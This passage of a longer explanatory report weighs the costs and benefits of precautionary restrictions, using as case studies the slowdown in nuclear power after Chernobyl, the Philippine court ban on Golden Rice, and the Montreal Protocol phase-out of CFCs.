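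Makarin and his co-authors warn against taking the total literally. Their pollution data start 15 years after Chernobyl, and a new plant may have replaced more or less fossil fuel in the 1980s than it does now. They also could not quantify the accidents avoided by having fewer reactors, but they did find that the existing reactors became more dangerous because democracies kept old ones running past their planned retirement. Compared with reactors elsewhere, those in democracies became 3.75 years older on average, and their predicted risk of an incident rose by about a quarter of the overall average.

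If the 389 reactors had opened at a steady pace, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years by now. At the historical rate, that would have meant roughly one more major accident. Even if it had killed 93,000 people, and each had lost 20 years of life, the loss would have been under 2 million life-years.

Another reason the 318 million is probably much too high is that it multiplies 389 reactors by the 816,000 life years saved by a whole plant, which may have several reactors. In *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Alex Tabarrok also considers the pollution index on the high side, but he is almost certain that Chernobyl killed more people by slowing reactor construction than it did directly.

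Poberejsky and Gex studied the effects of the Three Mile Island accident by comparing the United States with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match its reactor building before 1979. The United States ended up with about 200 fewer reactors than the synthetic version, and its nuclear patents were worth about $3 billion less. Reactors had grown more powerful as patents accumulated, so they inferred that without the accident reactors would now be about three times as powerful. By their estimate, nuclear power would then supply 94% of US electricity instead of 18%. Coal power would have disappeared by 2002 and gas power by 2010, and cleaner air would have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020.

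The tripling is very hard to believe because it implies typical reactors of about 3 gigawatts. France, which kept building through the 1980s, has none above 1.7 gigawatts. But 200 more reactors of ordinary size could have produced about 1,600 TWh a year, roughly four-fifths of what American coal plants generated at their 2007 peak.

At about ten lost years per death, Poberejsky and Gex's estimate of 2.3 million deaths comes to 23 million life years. Makarin's team attributes 141 million lost life years to the United States alone, with 173 missing reactors. That is six times as many, even though Poberejsky and Gex assume that nuclear power replaced nearly all American coal and gas. Both studies suggest a loss of millions of life years, but their estimates differ too much to establish how many.

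### What the estimates depend on

**Coal as the substitute.** The *Lancet* rates imply that replacing all of Germany's lost nuclear output with gas would have caused about 150 deaths a year instead of 1,100. Wind and solar power would have caused almost none. Ozone-depleting chemicals were easier to give up partly because industry found much less harmful replacements.

The phase-out may have encouraged Germany to build renewables faster, since the government raised its 2020 target from 30% to 35% of electricity after Fukushima. When Jarvis and colleagues credited the phase-out with an extra 30 TWh a year of renewable output by 2020, their estimate of its cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion, because the extra output grew slowly while the reactors closed at once. As long as coal plants are running, new wind farms can replace coal instead of nuclear power. Germany's coal use has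 fallen a long way since 2011, but it would very probably have fallen further with the reactors still open.

**The earlier building trend.** Makarin's team assumes that construction would have continued at its pre-1986 pace. That assumption has the same weakness as Peltzman's estimate of missing drugs, because other things changed too. Electricity demand had been growing more slowly than planners expected, and US utilities made 40% of their reactor cancellations before Three Mile Island. AIER (2026), a history of US nuclear policy from a free-market think tank, dates the end of new orders to 1979, so Chernobyl can't have stopped them, at least in the United States. Tabarrok infers from the count of operating reactors that Three Mile Island had little effect on construction, but that count could not have shown the effect until years later, because most reactors that opened in the early 1980s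 resulted from decisions made a decade earlier.

Chernobyl gave nuclear power's competitors an opportunity to lobby against it. In the 1986 election cycle, US fossil fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40% relative to other firms', and politicians who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches after the accident. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) also finds that reactor construction slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. These patterns suggest that lobbying contributed to the slowdown, though they do not show how many reactors it stopped.

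**Regulation or cost.** If reactors were simply a bad investment, restricting them did much less harm than these studies imply. The Cato Institute (2022) reports that construction costs rose 190% among American reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before Three Mile Island. The accident cannot explain that increase, but regulation might, because regulators were already adding requirements. AIER blames regulators and also subsidies that encouraged utilities to build bigger plants before they had mastered smaller ones. Costs also rose in France, Canada and West Germany, though by less. Regulation probably explains a good part of the American increase, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of poor management and unfinished designs.

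Whether the 389 missing reactors would have been worth building depends heavily on what they would have cost. Recent Chinese reactors cost about $2 billion each, while two in Georgia were expected to cost $23 billion between them after large overruns. All 389 would have cost about $0.8 trillion at the Chinese price and $4.5 trillion at the Georgian one. If the true health benefit was a tenth of the published figure, or 32 million life years, and each life year was worth $100,000, the benefit would be $3.2 trillion. That would justify building the reactors at the Chinese price but not, on health grounds alone, at the Georgian one.

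### A very large accident, and weapons

Jarvis and his co-authors also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to be worth its cost. They assumed that the phase-out removed 21 years of nuclear generation at a cost of $12 billion a year, or about $250 billion in all. The highest estimate of Fukushima's cost is $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even only if it prevented a one-in-three chance of such an accident in Germany. With the lower published estimates of the phase-out's cost, the break-even risk is about 10–25%.

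Germany's nuclear phase-out avoided only a small risk of a major accident. By one estimate, the world has an even chance of a Fukushima-scale accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its chance of such an accident over 21 years was at most about 1%. Even with the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost and the highest accident rate, an accident would have to cost over $7 trillion to justify the closures, nearly twice Germany's annual output.

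An accident that large is conceivable. Used fuel must spend years in pools of water, and US utilities pack theirs tightly to save money. Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel (2017) warn that tightly packed fuel could catch fire if an accident or terrorist attack drained the pool. Such a fire might force people to leave an area larger than New Jersey. At Germany's average population density, about five million people would have to move, compared with roughly 150,000 at Fukushima. This risk would change the balance only if such a fire were nearly as likely as a Fukushima-scale accident, and there is little evidence that it is. Utilities can also reduce the danger without closing reactors by moving older fuel into dry casks.

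The spread of nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss, and none of these estimates includes it. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, and used fuel contains plutonium. India made the bomb it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If expanding nuclear power raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 50 million people by 1 in 45,000, the expected loss would be about 1,100 lives a year, as many as Germany's extra coal smoke killed.

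Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of war, but it depends heavily on where the reactors are. Keeping old reactors open in Germany, which already had the technology and had renounced nuclear weapons, added very little risk. Building them in countries with no nuclear industry could add much more, especially if those countries also wanted their own enrichment plants. Most of the slowdown after Chernobyl was in democracies that already had reactors, so the risk of spreading weapons is a weaker argument for that slowdown than for limits on exports.

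### Policy in 2026

Several governments have turned back towards nuclear power. In 2024 the US Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what reactor owners must pay after an accident. In 2025 President Trump ordered the US regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law the same year. In January 2026 the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at another plant, the company's first restart since the disaster. Germany, by contrast, had no working reactors at the start of 2026.

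The evidence is much stronger for keeping existing reactors open than for building new ones. An existing reactor is cheap to run, and closing it means burning more fossil fuel almost immediately, as happened in Germany and Japan. A new one in the West can cost over $10 billion and take a decade to build, and by the time it opens there may be much less coal power left to replace.

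## Genetically modified crops: Golden Rice and the precautionary principle

Many governments still ban or delay genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered with recombinant DNA techniques, because a new gene might do unforeseen damage. GM crops have been on sale since the mid-1990s, and extensive reviews have found no harm to the people who eat them. Nuclear reactors, by contrast, had already had serious accidents when governments turned against them. Restricting Golden Rice, a GM crop meant to prevent blindness and death in children, may forgo a very large benefit.

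### A rice that supplies vitamin A

People get vitamin A from foods such as eggs and liver, or make it from beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots. Families who live mainly on white rice often get too little of either. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five are deficient in vitamin A. The deficiency weakens their immune systems and blinds 250,000–500,000 of them a year, more than half of whom die within a year of losing their sight.

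Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who worked in Switzerland and Germany, inserted genes that restart its production in the grain, turning the grain yellow. They had a prototype in 1999 and donated the technology to poor farmers, according to PhilRice's *Malusog Rice*. PhilRice, the Philippine government's rice research institute, develops the crop with the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI).

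In a 2012 trial with Chinese children, 60 grams of Golden Rice, roughly half a cup, supplied about 60% of the recommended daily vitamin A. The journal later retracted the study because the researchers could not document proper consent and ethical review, not because the measurements were wrong.

### Approval and reversal in the Philippines

PhilRice applied in February 2017 to field-test Golden Rice and have it approved as food. Regulators allowed field trials in May 2019 and use as food that December (Bedford 2020, *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*). In July 2021 they issued the world's first permit to grow it commercially. Farmers in selected provinces had begun planting by late 2022, according to ISAAA's *Philippines Continues Biotech Lead in Southeast Asia* (2022).

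In October 2022 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, which protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear evidence. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit. It also stopped work on Bt eggplant, which carries a bacterial gene that protects it from an insect.

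Ong (2024), the justice who wrote the decision, reasoned that grave harm was possible because scientists disagreed about the risks. Government agencies did almost no monitoring of their own and waited for complaints or new studies. The biosafety committee for one trial site was also required to include an elected local official, but PhilRice asked to add one only after it had the trial permit. The court held that this invalidated the trial permit, and with it the planting permit.

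At the hearings, one expert said that monitoring people's health makes no sense when assessors have found no specific risk to look for. A witness critical of the regulators replied that "if you don't look you won't find". She described "sige-sige" corn, a cross between GM corn and a traditional white corn, which had spread among farmers in Mindanao without a permit. Her example shows that modified genes can spread without regulatory oversight, but not that they have harmed anyone.

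The court also froze applications for all other GM organisms, but lifted that freeze in August 2024. The winning side had asked for a change because the country imports GM corn and soya for animal feed, according to Inquirer's *CA: Only Bt eggplant, Golden Rice covered by ruling banning GMOs*. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the appeal was undecided and the ban was still in force. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions Supreme Court rulings on the two crops but gives no dates, and these may be the earlier decisions.

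The ban has not stopped other GM crops. Philippine farmers grow GM corn on 741,000 hectares, and in April 2026 regulators approved a second GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). MASIPAG wants that approval suspended too. It argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that modified seed will leave farmers in debt.

### What ten years of delay cost India

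Wesseler and Zilberman calculated how costly the Indian government must have thought Golden Rice was, if it was rational to delay the crop from 2002 to 2012.

Wesseler and Zilberman took their data from earlier work by Alexander Stein and colleagues. Vitamin A deficiency killed about 71,600 Indian children a year. Together, these deaths and the disabilities it caused amounted to 2.3 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) annually, each equal to one year of healthy life lost. In Stein's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would prevent 204,000 DALYs a year, about 9% of the total. Wesseler and Zilberman valued a DALY at only $500, discounted future benefits at 3% a year and assumed they would continue forever. The benefits came to $2.78 billion and the costs of publicity and breeding to $20 million, for a net value of $2.764 billion.

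In their model, the government suspects that the rice has a further, irreversible cost, *G*. It can approve the rice at once and accept *G*, or wait for information that takes ten years to arrive on average. There is then an even chance that *G* turns out to be zero and the government approves. Otherwise it never does. In billions of dollars, the two choices are worth

approving now: 2.764 − *G*

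waiting: ½ × 0.772 × 2.764 = 1.067,

where 0.772 is the discount for the delay. Waiting is better only if *G* is more than about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for ten years. In Stein's optimistic scenario the threshold is $11.6 billion. On the pessimistic figures, the ten-year delay cost 1.42 million life years after discounting, or 2.04 million without it.

Wesseler and Zilberman include in *G* anything that made officials reluctant, such as lobbying or fear of losing votes, so the $1.7 billion is not an estimate of how dangerous the rice is. The threshold also depends heavily on the even chance of eventual approval. A delay certain to end after ten years would have cost $707 million, so more than half of the threshold comes from the possibility that India would never approve the rice. With a 90% chance of eventual approval, the threshold falls to about $840 million.

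The model's treatment of *G* is also flawed. A government that confirmed a cost of $1.7 billion should still approve a crop worth $2.76 billion, yet the model assumes it would refuse. The $1.7 billion figure makes sense only as an average of two equally likely outcomes, no cost and a cost of $3.4 billion.

Wesseler and Zilberman also conclude that opponents gain most by raising doubts shortly before a decision. If the answer will come soon, little is lost by waiting for it, so a smaller suspected cost justifies the wait. But by their own numbers, cutting the expected wait from ten years to two lowers the suspected cost needed to justify waiting only from $1.70 billion to $1.46 billion.

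### Regulation or technology?

The count of lost life years depends less on the model than on whether farmers could have planted the rice in 2002. Critics pointed out that no country was growing it even in 2016. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied that experienced breeders had expected that 2002 date, and that regulation had caused the delay.

The date is hard to defend. The early rice had about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. In 2005, scientists announced a version with more than 20 times as much, which Stein's estimates assume. Breeders then had to cross the new genes into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. When Indian scientists crossed one version into Swarna, a popular local rice, the plants were stunted and yielded poorly because the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene that controls growth. IRRI also reported disappointing yields from its Philippine trials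 in 2014. Low yields could have ruined the project, since farmers bear the loss while the benefit goes to the children who eat the rice.

Regulation made such failures more damaging. Inserted genes land in a different place each time, and regulators require a separate safety file for each insertion, or event. Developers therefore chose a single event and crossed it into one variety after another. Wesseler and Zilberman argue that under lighter rules they could have inserted the genes into many varieties at once and kept the plants that grew well. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many years it would have saved. Regulation caused a little less than half of the loss they calculated if the rice could not have been ready before 2007 under any rules, and none of the loss in that decade if breeders needed until 2012 anyway.

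Blame for the later delay is easier to assign. The Philippine permits took four years and five months, though some of that time was spent on trials that any careful breeder would have run. The court's decision caused all of the delay since April 2024.

Critics also doubt that the rice would do much good. Philippine opponents cited an Indian study that found beta-carotene breaks down quickly in storage, so farmers would have to vacuum-pack their unmilled rice. Losing beta-carotene would reduce the benefits, but even in the pessimistic scenario they are about 140 times the cost of introducing the rice. The rice could lose most of its beta-carotene and still be worth introducing, as long as it yielded as well as other rice.

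Vitamin A capsules are a more serious rival to Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman argue that capsules and fortified foods have existed for years without ending the deficiency, and that Golden Rice would save a DALY for $3–19, much less than the alternatives. They accept that the rice is unnecessary wherever affordable alternatives work, and that deficiency had already fallen in the Philippines. Stein measured the deficiency that remained in India despite existing programmes, so the estimate already accounts for the capsules in use at the time. It does not account for better programmes later, so assuming that the benefits would last forever overstates them.

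India probably lost far fewer than 1.4 million life years to regulation by 2012, unless Golden Rice would have worked much better than in the pessimistic scenario. Even a tenth of that would be a large loss to accept in order to avoid a harm that nobody has found.

### Weak and strong precaution

Opponents of GM crops usually appeal to the precautionary principle. The weak form of the principle only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not treat scientific uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. Governments can still weigh costs and benefits, and hardly anyone objects to this weak form.

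A strong version of the precautionary principle requires restricting a technology until someone proves it safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) argues that the Court of Appeals misread the Rio Declaration. The declaration calls for cost-effective measures and does not say that uncertainty is enough for a ban. But the judges were also following Philippine court rules, which are stricter. Under these rules, when the link between an activity and environmental harm is uncertain, judges must apply the principle and give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt. The court ordered the agencies to submit "proof of safety" before planting could resume. No test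 can prove that a food will never hurt anyone, though agencies can set up a monitoring system.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. It would forbid both planting Golden Rice, which might do harm, and banning it, which might leave children blind. The principle seems usable only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They fear losses more than they value gains they have never had, and they tend to trust whatever seems natural. Germany's reactor closures had the same problem, since they replaced a feared nuclear risk with pollution from coal.

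Defenders can answer that the principle should apply only to the gravest dangers. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed this idea in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule maximin is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that anyone who followed it would never cross a road, for fear of being run over. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

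- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the decision-makers could not accept.
- The feared outcomes are realistic, not merely imaginable.

Golden Rice fails at least the second condition of Gardiner's principle, because it could save children's lives and sight. A rich country whose people already eat well comes closer to meeting that condition, since a GM crop might save its shoppers only a little money. The principle can therefore support caution in Europe without supporting it in India. In either place, opponents would still have to describe a realistic catastrophe.

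### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that GM crops could cause severe harm to public health or the environment on a global scale. Their strong version of the precautionary principle covers only actions suspected of risking such harm, and it holds that these actions should wait until scientists are nearly certain that they are safe. They compare the danger to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who loses everything cannot win it back, however good the odds on the next bet.

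Suppose a practice has a probability *p* of causing ruin each year. The probability of ruin within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

However small *p* is, ruin becomes almost certain if people take the risk for long enough. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that no benefit can justify such a risk, because ruin also ends all future benefits. They apply the rule narrowly. For example, they would leave nuclear reactors to ordinary risk management because nuclear accidents do local damage.

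The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that *p* stays the same. If people learn to make the practice safer, the total risk can stay small. For example, an annual risk that starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls by a tenth each year never adds up to more than 1%. People can also abandon the practice if they see signs of trouble while the damage is still reversible.

The arithmetic also applies to background risk. A world without a technology may still face a yearly chance of ruin, for example from war or disease. If the technology would reduce that chance by more than the risk it adds, refusing it brings ruin sooner on average.

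If any chance of ruin outweighs every benefit, policy can rest on far-fetched scenarios. Wesseler and Zilberman cite a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should worship God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that a jealous Odin might punish them for it, and nobody can completely rule out Odin either. Similarly, someone could imagine a future famine that only GM crops would prevent. Taleb and his co-authors call the appeal to famine deceptive, like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. That comparison is fair only if GM crops carry a risk of ruin.

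### Do modified crops risk ruin?

The safety record alone is not enough to judge the risk of catastrophe from GM crops. Farmers have grown them commercially for about 30 years without a catastrophe, but a practice with a 9% chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 6% chance of going 30 years without one. Any judgment of the risk therefore has to rest on how a disaster could happen.

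Taleb and his co-authors point out that breeders traditionally made small changes and tested them locally over many generations. A company can now insert a gene from an unrelated species and sell the seed worldwide within a few years. Living things also multiply, so nobody can reliably recall them. The sige-sige corn supports that part of their argument. But a gene that cannot be recalled is ruinous only if it does enormous harm, and they do not identify one that would. Conventional breeders also make large, untested changes, sometimes by using radiation to cause random mutations.

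Their more convincing concern is that the world might come to depend on a few nearly identical crops, which one disease could destroy. In 1970, a fungus killed about 15% of the United States corn crop because most of the corn shared a trait that made it vulnerable. That trait came from conventional breeding, and seed companies replaced it within about two years. The danger therefore depends on how many varieties farmers plant, not on how breeders made them. Strict regulation can increase it. Plant scientists quoted by Wesseler and Zilberman warned in 2005 that approving each event (a specific insertion of DNA) separately reduces diversity, because breeders must cross the same event into every variety.

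Golden Rice is unlikely to cause ruin. Beta-carotene is already common in food, and producing it in the grain seems unlikely to help a weed spread. If farmers were disappointed with the rice, they could plant something else the next season. Bt eggplant deserves somewhat more caution because insect resistance could help a wild relative spread, though the likely result would be a tougher weed rather than a global disaster. Regulators could set stricter conditions for traits that might spread in the wild than for other traits, much as the early rules for gene splicing matched precautions to the estimated risk. The Court of Appeals instead stopped both crops with the same order.

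## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a phase-out with substitutes

Chemists described how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer years before anyone observed it, whereas nobody has found a harm from Golden Rice. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to end nearly all of it. The phase-out averted very large harm at a fairly low cost, mainly because industry found alternatives for almost every use of CFCs.

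### How CFCs destroy ozone

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley's team, working for General Motors, found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled just as well and were neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. Halons, related chemicals that contain bromine, put out fires without ruining equipment.

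CFCs are so stable that they last for decades in the air, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. The ozone there, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart and free their chlorine, which would then destroy ozone in two steps:

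Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction with ozone leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The risk is inherent in CFCs because any that escape do the same damage, however well they were made. Better seals and recycling could reduce leaks but not emissions from spray cans, which release the gas by design.

### Acting before proof

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The case for further restrictions then seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated eventual ozone loss at about 7% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979, but only 2–4% in 1984.

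In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The models left out chemical reactions that happen on cloud particles. According to NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, these particles form in the very cold air that a ring of winds traps over Antarctica.

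When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or a change in the winds had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements that month. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer ones ten years longer. These cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up, but governments had committed to reviewing the rules as the science changed. In 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to the start of 1996. Developing countries followed in 2010.

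It was reasonable to act before the proof arrived. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reproduces official US estimates from the time of the treaty. They put the cost to the United States at $21 billion and the benefit, mostly lives saved, at $3,575 billion. If *p* is the probability that the chemists were right, the cuts were worthwhile when

*p* × 3,575 > 21,

which means when *p* was above about 0.6%. Even if officials had overstated the benefit tenfold, a 6% chance would have been enough.

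### The world avoided

Several teams have simulated what would have happened without the treaty. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) used a model that links atmospheric chemistry to climate, and let emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals grow by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone, and by 2065 it had lost two-thirds. Summer sunlight in a city such as Washington would then have burned pale skin in about five minutes.

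To estimate how much the treaty had already achieved, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) ran a chemistry model with the weather of recent years and the same 3% growth. They found that the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013 without the treaty. A more modest comparison, which doesn't depend on an assumed growth rate, comes from the 2026 hole. It covered about 25 million square kilometres on average and was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of unusual winds. NOAA quotes Newman's estimate that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak level of 2000.

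The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates cancers by calculating the ozone loss from emissions, then the extra ultraviolet light at each latitude, and then the extra cases, using the observed relation between ultraviolet exposure and cancer rates. Its 2020 figures are much higher than those it published in 2015. A study for Environment Canada (1997) and one by Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013) cover the whole world.

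| Estimate | People and period | Skin cancers avoided | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment Canada | World, to 2060 | 20.6 million | 333,500 |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | World, in 2030 | 2 million a year | Not estimated |
| EPA, 2015 | Americans born 1890–2100 | Over 280 million | 1.6 million |
| EPA, 2020 | Americans born 1890–2100 | 443 million | 2.3 million |

The EPA's totals for one country exceed the Canadian total for the world largely because they cover a much longer period. Someone born in 2100 might develop skin cancer in 2170, after decades with little ozone overhead. The EPA also assumes that people would spend as much time in the sun as before, although many would surely cover up or stay indoors. These changes would save lives, but having to make them would itself be a considerable loss.

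CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. IISD, a think tank that covers environmental negotiations, reports an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) simulated a world without the treaty, including the effect of ultraviolet light on plants, which would grow less and absorb less carbon dioxide. By the end of the century, the gases themselves added about 1.7°C of warming and the reduced plant growth added another 0.5–1.0°C, depending on how badly ultraviolet light harms plants.

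Results for later dates in these simulations depend more on the assumed growth in emissions. Emissions that grow by 3% a year are ten times as high after 78 years, while at 1% they only double. The simulations also assume that governments would have done nothing for decades while the ozone layer collapsed. The figures for 2065 and beyond are therefore best read as estimates of the harm from never acting.

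### What the phase-out cost

American companies warned that about $135 billion of equipment depended on CFCs. Most of it never needed early replacement, because owners could recycle the old gas, convert their machines or wait until they wore out.

Officials also overestimated the cost. In 1988 the EPA expected a 50% cut to cost $3.55 per kilogram of CFC avoided, according to figures that Hart Hodges of the Economic Policy Institute compiled in 1997. By 1993 it expected a complete phase-out to cost $2.45 per kilogram. James Hammitt (2000) compared early forecasts with the prices firms later paid for scarce CFCs and found that the forecasts were too high for the two most widely used compounds.

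The forecasters had priced the substitutes they knew about. Electronics companies then found they could clean many circuit boards with water, or solder them in a way that needed no cleaning. Makers of spray cans had already switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than CFCs but flammable.

Environment Canada put the worldwide cost of the phase-out at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. That is partly a forecast too, and nobody has published a full account of what firms and consumers spent. But even if the only benefit were the 333,500 avoided deaths that the same study estimated, the cost would be about $700,000 per death avoided, less than a tenth of the value that Jarvis and his co-authors put on a life when they assessed Germany's reactor closures.

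The phase-out did hurt some users, including asthma patients, whose inhalers once contained CFCs. When the United States banned CFC versions of the most common inhaler at the end of 2008, patented replacements displaced cheap generics. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that insured patients' average payment per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, and that inhaler use fell slightly.

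### Why the balance was so favourable

The substitutes made the largest difference. Families lost almost nothing when their refrigerators contained a new gas. Germany, by contrast, replaced much of its nuclear power with coal, and it is disputed whether narrower AI could replace superintelligence. Some substitutes for CFCs were not yet products in 1987. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop them, because a gas that cost several times as much as a CFC had no market while CFCs remained legal.

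Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to supervise. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the total, but CFCs provided only about 2% of its revenue. It could also expect to sell the replacements, which were harder for small competitors to make.

The treaty allowed exemptions where no feasible alternative existed. A government could request continued production for a use that was necessary for health or safety, or critical for society. Inhalers qualified for years. Aircraft still carry halon, taken from recycled stocks, because nothing else puts out engine fires as well at so little weight. In 2026, according to the trade publication Refindustry, delegates discussed extending that use for up to 50 years. These exemptions did little harm to the ozone layer and kept the phase-out from grounding airliners or depriving asthma patients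 of treatment.

Poorer countries had less reason to join because they had caused little of the damage and many of their people wanted to buy their first refrigerator. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. In 1990 rich countries also set up the Multilateral Fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to substitutes, and China and India joined the treaty within two years. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, about half of it left over from earlier years. It also reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

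### Would industry have changed anyway?

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) argued that the treaty at first did little more than formalize cuts that countries would have made voluntarily. Emissions fell in many countries between 1986 and 1989, before the limits took full effect, and they fell more in richer countries, as would be expected if countries were acting in their own interest. The US estimates give this argument some support. By those estimates, Americans would have gained $1,373 billion even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, far more than the $21 billion cost.

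But countries could make the early cuts cheaply by giving up spray cans, and companies that made cuts in 1988 already knew limits were coming. The preceding decade is better evidence of what industry would have done on its own. CFC production fell after 1974 as consumers abandoned sprays, then rose again in the 1980s as refrigeration, foam and solvents grew. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if rules created a market.

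Without the treaty, rich countries would probably have restricted CFCs on their own in the 1990s, once they knew what had caused the ozone hole. Developing countries would have been much less likely to follow so soon, with no fund and no threat to their trade. The treaty therefore brought the phase-out forward and made it global. That benefit is smaller than the simulations imply, but probably still worth many times what the treaty cost.

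### Catching the CFC-11 cheats

Production of CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make foam, should have stopped worldwide by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses. Sunlight destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, but the concentration was falling by only about 1% a year because old foam and equipment still leaked. After 2012 the decline slowed by half. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues (2018) calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, more than old products could explain. The concentration had increased in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, so the source was in the north. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose together with other pollutants carried from eastern Asia.

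The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 of the 21 companies it contacted admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped to about their earlier level.

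The cheating did little damage because scientists noticed it early. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a simulation study published in 2019, showed almost no effect up to that point. But foam releases its gas slowly, so factories might have made about six times as much CFC-11 as had escaped. If they had, and production took ten years to end, the ozone hole would recover about two years later than it otherwise would.

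Catching the next offender may be harder. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase in CFC-11 emissions, because few stations can trace emissions to a region and large parts of the world have none nearby. Governments discussed new stations in November 2026 but could not agree on how to run them. The gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, is also unexplained.

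### Replacements that warm the climate

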